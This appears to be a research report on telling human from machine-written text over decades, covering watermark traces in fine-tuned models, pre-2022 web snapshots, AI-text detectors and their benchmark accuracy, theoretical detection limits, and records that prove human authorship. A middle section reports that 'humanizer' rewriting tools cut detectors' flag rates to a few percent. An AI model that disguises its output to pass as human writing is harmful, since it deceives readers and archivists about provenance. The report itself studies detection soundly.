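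The trace is too weak to find in ordinary output. To detect it, someone with the key feeds watermarked text into the suspect model and checks whether the model tends to predict next words from the green list. By scoring 225,000 predictions, the team found the trace when 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked, a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. For outsiders who could see only the model's answers to detect the trace, about 10% of the text had to be watermarked.

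When the researchers failed to discard repeated word combinations, the test gave seemingly conclusive evidence that a model had trained on watermarked text when it had not. Further fine-tuning on human text weakened the trace without erasing it, but the watermark's design mattered more. When the watermark's list depended on one preceding token, the trace was very strong, but with four it almost disappeared. Lists that depend on more tokens are harder to forge, so a company may have to choose between a watermark that resists forgery and one that leaves a trace.

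The experiments covered fine-tuning on about 14 million tokens. They don't show what happens when watermarked text makes up a small part of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Radioactivity can't be used to clean a corpus, because it shows only that the training data included watermarked text, not which documents to remove. A historian in 2056 with an old open model and the right key might use it to find out whose output the model's makers trained it on.

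### Snapshots from before 2022

Developers who want human text without checking every page can use web snapshots from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 pages from snapshots taken between 2019 and 2021, and it flagged two as AI-generated. A few other pages probably came from early models such as GPT-2, and some were surely older kinds of automated spam. For most purposes, though, this material is clean.

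A page in a web snapshot captured in 2019 must have existed by then, so no one needs to examine its style or find a watermark. The capture date is much stronger evidence than the date on the page, because a site can put any date on an article. As in an archive, the guarantee depends on who has held the snapshot, since someone could add new pages to a copy of an old one.

The 30 snapshots from those three years contain perhaps 48 billion captures with usable text, though many pages appear repeatedly. The results on accumulated data support keeping old and rare material in every future training set, and these snapshots can supply it. Researchers can also use them as a baseline for measuring false alarms, as Visokay's team did.

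The old snapshots contain nothing about the flood of 2026, or about any law, discovery or slang from after 2021. A model trained only on them would be 35 years out of date in 2056. Developers will also need recent human writing, and the snapshots can't help them find it. Shumailov and colleagues expected records of genuine human interaction to become more valuable for this reason.

Control of the old snapshots is uneven. Anyone can download Common Crawl's snapshots, and many organisations have copies, so some would survive the loss of the foundation. But publishers have asked it to delete their articles, and later downloads may be less complete. Search companies have their own old crawls, which outsiders can't use, and the Internet Archive limits bulk access to its collection. A company that saved its own copy of the web in 2021 may have text that a newcomer in 2040 can't buy.

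### Which harms call for provenance

| Harm | What prevents it | Does it take a provenance signal on each document? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that grow with each generation | Keeping old data when new data arrive | No |
| Loss of rare facts and styles | Old snapshots, plus recent text known to be human | Only for text from after 2021 |
| One error that looks like many sources | Tracing pages to a common origin | Yes, and a watermark isn't enough |
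| Leaked test answers | Text matching, canary strings, new or secret tests | It helps, but copies lose it |
| Transcripts without their context | Keeping the explanation with the text | Yes |
| Stories about misbehaving AI | Adding better examples, filtering by subject | No |

Model collapse gets the most attention, but it is thus among the harms that depend least on provenance. The stronger reason to keep provenance is that it answers ordinary questions about a document, such as who published it, when, and as part of what. A developer already has some of the answers when its crawler downloads a page, and loses them only if its own software discards them. The web address and capture date take up perhaps 100 bytes per page, so a memory card could hold those for an average Common Crawl snapshot, about 160 gigabytes in total.

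## Telling human text from machine text when no mark remains

Suppose the eyewitness account of the flood reaches the historian as bare text, with no web address, capture date or readable watermark. She can analyse its style with a forensic detector, try to date it, and look for evidence outside the text, such as drafts or people who knew the author.

Detectors get most of the attention because institutions already act on their results. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran every submission to one of its tracks through Pangram, a commercial detector, and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review (Nakajima and Mizuno, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, 2026).

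### How forensic detectors work

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so anyone with a model can measure how predictable a text is. The usual measure is perplexity. If a model gives the T words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T).

If a language model gave every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Machine-written text tends to have lower perplexity than human text because models choose likely words more often than people do.

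Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort detectors into three families:

- **Token statistics.** These detectors compute perplexity or a similar measure with one model and flag text that is too predictable.
- **Zero-shot detectors.** These also use a model's probabilities, but compare them with something else, such as a second model's probabilities for the same text. They need no examples of AI text to learn from.
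- **Classifiers.** These are neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI text.

According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram trains its classifier on human texts paired with closely matching AI texts, so that the network has to learn differences in style rather than subject. These differences can be quite simple. For example, Anthropic mentions that AI models overuse the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and the word "quietly".

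A plagiarism checker can show the earlier document that someone copied, but an AI detector returns only a label and a score, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. If the historian finds a detector's score from 2026 in an archive's files, she cannot retrace how the detector reached it.

### Tests on purely human and purely machine text

The best commercial detectors are now very accurate on text that comes entirely from a person or entirely from a simple prompt. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three of them in June 2026. It used 495 passages of about 500 words from blogs, fiction and scientific papers published before 2022. It also had three leading models write passages, some from a short prompt and some in imitation of a particular author's style.

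| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| AI passages missed, simple prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (under 1%) |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations of scientific writing missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

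A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, but other tests support the result. Pangram and GPTZero also made no errors on 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors, ranked Pangram first, and found that Originality.ai again tended to flag human writing.

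An earlier audit by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago used 1,992 human passages, from news stories to résumés. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of the audit, reports that Pangram's error rates were near zero on medium and long passages. An open-source classifier flagged 30% to 78% of the human text as machine-written. GPTZero objected that the researchers had read the wrong field in its results, and published a re-run in which it came first. The objection may be fair, but GPTZero was testing its own product.

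Short texts are harder to classify. Pangram's errors rose slightly on the audit's short passages, and Originality.ai often gave no answer for texts under 50 words, according to The Decoder. A two-line post about the flood gives the historian little to analyse.

### Edited text and deliberate disguise

Real documents often mix human and machine text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 published abstracts and write new abstracts from the articles. They then put everything through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to fool detectors.

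| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 15% | 9% |
| Originals with prose improved by AI | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| New abstracts written by AI | 97% | 84–85% |
| All AI versions after the humanizer | 2–3% | 4% |

So a researcher who wrote an abstract and had a model polish it was far more likely to be flagged than one who had a model write it and then disguised it. The polishing was fairly heavy, since the prompt asked the model to rewrite the text and not just correct its grammar. The team also didn't check whether the humanizer preserved the meaning. In the Chicago audit, Pangram performed well against a different humanizer, StealthGPT, so results with one humanizer may not apply to another.

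Some detectors can label text "mixed" as well as "human" or "AI". Counting mixed results as AI catches more edited text but also wrongly flags more human writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed and low-confidence results as AI.

Detectors also disagree more on real documents than the clean tests suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them as human. Some of that disagreement probably comes from articles that people and machines wrote together.

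### Writers with an unusual style

The best-known evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 of these writers' English essays through seven detectors. Schnell (2026) recounts in *Who Wrote This?* that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and that the rate fell to 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary. Using AI therefore made the essays look more human to the detectors. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and familiar constructions, which lowers perplexity.

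Schnell also cites a counterexample from Yang Jiang and colleagues, whose detectors for one standardised writing exam showed no disadvantage for non-native speakers. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported a significant gap only in texts under 300 words.

Park's team had access to 135,389 manuscripts by non-native academics, each before and after revision by a professional human editor. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-alarm rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. The 100% rate mainly reflects a badly chosen threshold, but the effect of editing is harder to dismiss. Editing lowered one detector's false-alarm rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%, although people had written both versions.

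None of these 13 was a leading commercial product. But Epoch AI's human passages came from well-known writers, so its zeros are weak reassurance that detectors wouldn't mistake the writing of a flood survivor who wrote plain English as a second language for AI. There is also anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

### Is there a limit that no detector can beat?

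Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on every possible detector that depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between a text's probability under the human source and its probability under the machine source. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

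At any threshold, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Averaging the limit over all false-alarm rates gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate could then catch at most 21% of machine texts.

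Sadasivan and colleagues assume that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text shrinks as models improve, but their proof doesn't establish that it is small. Their evidence for the assumption came from toy data and four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a reader often has more than one sample. If the samples are independent and come from the same source, the total variation distance between human and machine sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. The number needed for detection grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving TV quadruples the amount of text needed.

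Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of machine-written passages and 40% of human ones, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text is then 0.2. A reader who judges by one passage is right 60% of the time. If she goes by the majority of 25 independent passages from the same source, she is right 85% of the time, and with 101 passages she is right 98% of the time.

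In Chakraborty's experiment, using two samples instead of one raised the AUROC from 73% to 97%. If the scores followed bell curves, two equally informative samples would reach only about 81%, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

#### A paragraph, a book and an archive

The two results are compatible, as Schnell also concludes, but they matter for different amounts of text.

Sadasivan's limit can rule out detection for a single paragraph. If the distance between human and machine paragraphs of that kind is small, no future software will separate them, because the paragraph doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

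A book contains hundreds of passages, so even a faint difference between human and machine text can add up to near certainty. However, passages by one author on one subject are not independent, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that this dependence increases the number of passages needed. Mixed authorship also increases the amount of text needed. In the mathematical model in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026), the required number of sentences rises with the share of human-like passages.

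Because the documents in an archive of millions come from different sources, reading more of them doesn't help the historian judge whether a particular one is machine-written. More documents help only if she knows they share a source with it, as posts from one account do. She can still estimate what share of the archive is machine-written without knowing which documents are, by correcting for errors as in the section on image watermarks.

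*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) proves that enough editing can make machine text statistically identical to text from a human source. For example, if no word in any context is more than twice as likely to come from the machine as from the human source, replacing half the words in the right way would leave no evidence that a machine wrote the text, even in a whole book.

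#### What the tests imply about the distance

The gap between detection and false alarm rates can't exceed the total variation distance (TV), so good test results give a lower bound on TV. Pangram caught all of Epoch AI's simply prompted passages and flagged no human ones, so the TV between those two sets of 500-word texts must be close to 1. Sadasivan's expectation has therefore not come true so far for ordinary chatbot prose, even though the models tested are vastly better than GPT-2. This is probably because companies don't train chatbots to write like a typical person. When a model did imitate an author, the lower bound fell to about 0.9, and to about 0.75 for scientific writing. Sadasivan and colleagues predicted a change in this direction, but these values are still far from 0.2.

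The statistical distance between human and machine text also depends on the writer, the model and the prompt. Schnell points out that a schoolchild, a lawyer and a novelist write from different distributions, as do two models, or one model with two different prompts. A detector that can tell one writer from one model may fail on a pair nobody tested.

### Why the same detector can be right or wrong about most of its flags

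Assume that a detector catches 90% of machine-written documents and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The historian runs it on a million documents.

| Machine-written documents | Correctly flagged | Human documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (24%) | 216,000 | 7,600 | 97% |
| 50,000 (5%) | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

The top row uses the share of web pages with AI text in August 2026, from the previous section. The bottom row might describe a town's collection of residents' letters, where 92% of the flagged letters would be human-written.

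A lower false-alarm rate makes a flag much more likely to be right. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, a rate of 0.02%. At that rate, 82% of the flags in the bottom row would be right. But one error is too few to measure the rate precisely. The true rate could be as high as 0.11%, in which case only 45% of the flags would be right.

Schnell notes that a result such as "98% AI-generated" may be a raw score or the share of sentences that look machine-written. To turn it into the probability that a machine wrote the text, the historian in 2056 would need a base rate, and would have to estimate it for a collection whose makers are mostly dead or unreachable.

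### Models change faster than detectors

Nakajima and Mizuno measured how detection changes as new models arrive. They took 4,000 scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each one. The versions date from June 2023 to August 2026. They then trained detectors on different selections of the rewrites, each with a 1% false-alarm rate.

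A detector trained on the same model version it was tested on caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. One trained only on a company's earlier versions still caught more than 85% in 18 of 20 cases. In the other two, it caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. These were the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Pangram also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites (79.8%), but only 6.5% of GPT-5's.

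For old documents, the more important failure is that detectors trained on newer models miss text from older ones. Detectors trained on any of the three GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Companies have good reason to train their detectors on the models people currently use, so a commercial detector in 2050 could miss nearly all machine-written text from 2023.

Trying to cover every model also leads to errors. When the researchers ran 23 specialised detectors together, they flagged 11.9% of human abstracts as machine-written. A single detector trained on all 23 versions kept false alarms at 0.8%, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. By 2050 there will be many more versions to cover. A reliable date would help the historian narrow them down, since no later model could have written a text from September 2026.

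### People pick up the machines' words

Human writing is changing as well. Studies cited by Nakajima and Mizuno estimate that language models had modified at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and up to 22% of the content of computer science papers by September of that year. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became common in scientific writing. Since those words may have come straight from ChatGPT, researchers studied speech to find out whether people had adopted them.

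In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, screened for unscripted speech. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a mixture of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above the expected level after a little over a year. It later fell to 15% below the expected level, around the time people learned to recognise it as a sign of AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

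The same team had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a moderate rise in the use of AI-associated words in 22.1 million words from podcasts, while synonyms of those words showed no clear trend. Of the 20 AI-associated words, 14 became more common and six, including "crucial" and "realm", became less common.

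These shifts concern a few dozen words and are probably too small to defeat a good detector today. Over decades they could matter more, particularly for people who grow up talking to chatbots. Already, we can't tell from Karr's results whether the 2023–2025 abstracts that the detectors flagged involved AI or whether researchers were simply writing more like machines than they had ten years earlier.

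### Could a detector in 2050 judge a text from 2025?

The best argument for optimism is that old models can be kept and run again. All 23 versions in Nakajima and Mizuno's study were still available in September 2026, and nine have weights that anyone can download. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 3, from 2024, as a supported model. With a preserved model, researchers in 2050 could generate as many new samples as they liked and train a detector for that exact version, the kind of detector that had the 99.9% detection rate. They could also compute the model's own probabilities for a suspicious text, which zero-shot detectors need to perform at their best.

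But three years of availability is weak evidence that a model will last twenty-five, especially if it exists only on a company's servers. Even with a preserved model, the historian won't have the prompts people typed or the hidden instructions that shaped the chatbot's style. Nakajima and Mizuno knew exactly which prompts had produced their rewrites.

A detector also needs human text from 2025 for comparison, and text that is certainly human is hard to find. Anderson and colleagues call this problem "human-authorship indeterminacy" and used unscripted speech to get around it. Text from before 2022 is safe to use but slightly out of date. Archives could make the task much easier by saving samples now of each model's dated output and of writing that people produced under supervision.

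With those samples, a detector in 2050 could probably recognise a long, unedited text from a preserved model. It would be far less reliable for a single paragraph, a disguised text, or text from a model that nobody kept.

### Text that people and machines wrote together

Much of what people wrote in 2025 and 2026 has no correct label as human or machine text. Schnell describes a writer who uses AI only to fix grammar, another who takes an outline from a model but writes every sentence, and a third who rebuilds a machine's draft paragraph by paragraph. Someone has to decide which of these texts count as AI-written before anyone can measure a detector's accuracy, and a school, a publisher and a historian may reasonably decide differently.

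Schnell's own article is an example, since readers know how it was written only because Schnell recorded it. GPT-5.6 Pro suggested structures and titles and generated portions of early drafts, and Schnell chose the problem, rewrote most sections and corrected errors.

Better software can't recover how a text was written, because different writing processes can produce the same words. A perfect detector of machine wording would, like a watermark, flag a true account that a chatbot had reworded and pass a hoax that someone had typed by hand.

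### Proving that a person wrote something

Evidence that a person wrote a text is often easier to keep at the time of writing than to find later. The methods of keeping it differ in what they can prove.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted date before 2020 | No modern chatbot wrote the text | Who wrote it |
| Trusted date after 2022 | Which models could have been involved | Whether any of them was |
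| Author's certification | The author accepted responsibility for the claim | Whether the claim is true |
| Signed and time-stamped drafts | The text developed in these steps, by these dates | Whether the words came from another screen |
| Writing under supervision | This person can write like this | Who wrote a different text |
| Questioning the author | The author knows the subject | Who chose the words |

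An old date is the strongest evidence that a person wrote a text, and the easiest to use, as long as the date comes from an archive, a library's records or a log of hashes. Epoch AI relied on such dates for its human passages, taking blogs and fiction from web archive captures made before 2022.

Certification depends on the author's honesty. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has let authors register books as "Human Authored" since 2025, essentially on their word. A false statement could damage a writer's reputation, which gives readers some reason to trust the label on a book by a novelist with a career to protect, but much less reason to trust it on an anonymous account of a flood.

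Drafts are more informative. If the survivor's word processor had saved a version every ten minutes, signed each one and had it time-stamped, and somebody had renewed the time-stamps, the historian could see the account grow over six weeks, with false starts and deleted passages. The survivor could still have copied sentences from a chatbot, and an AI agent could produce a convincing series of drafts. But a forger would have had to do this in 2026, because someone who decides in 2040 to invent a witness can't obtain time-stamps from fourteen years earlier.

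Schnell recommends questioning the author, because each answer can lead to a better question, while the evidence in a finished text is fixed. A survivor who was 40 during the flood would be 70 in 2056, so the historian may still be able to question them. But the survivor's memory will have faded over thirty years, so failing to remember a detail would prove little.

If the author is dead or unknown, the historian can check the content instead. Suppose an archive captured the account two days after the flood, and it mentions a collapsed footbridge that no newspaper or public post reported until the following week. Whoever supplied the details probably saw the bridge or spoke to someone who had, even if Claude wrote every sentence.
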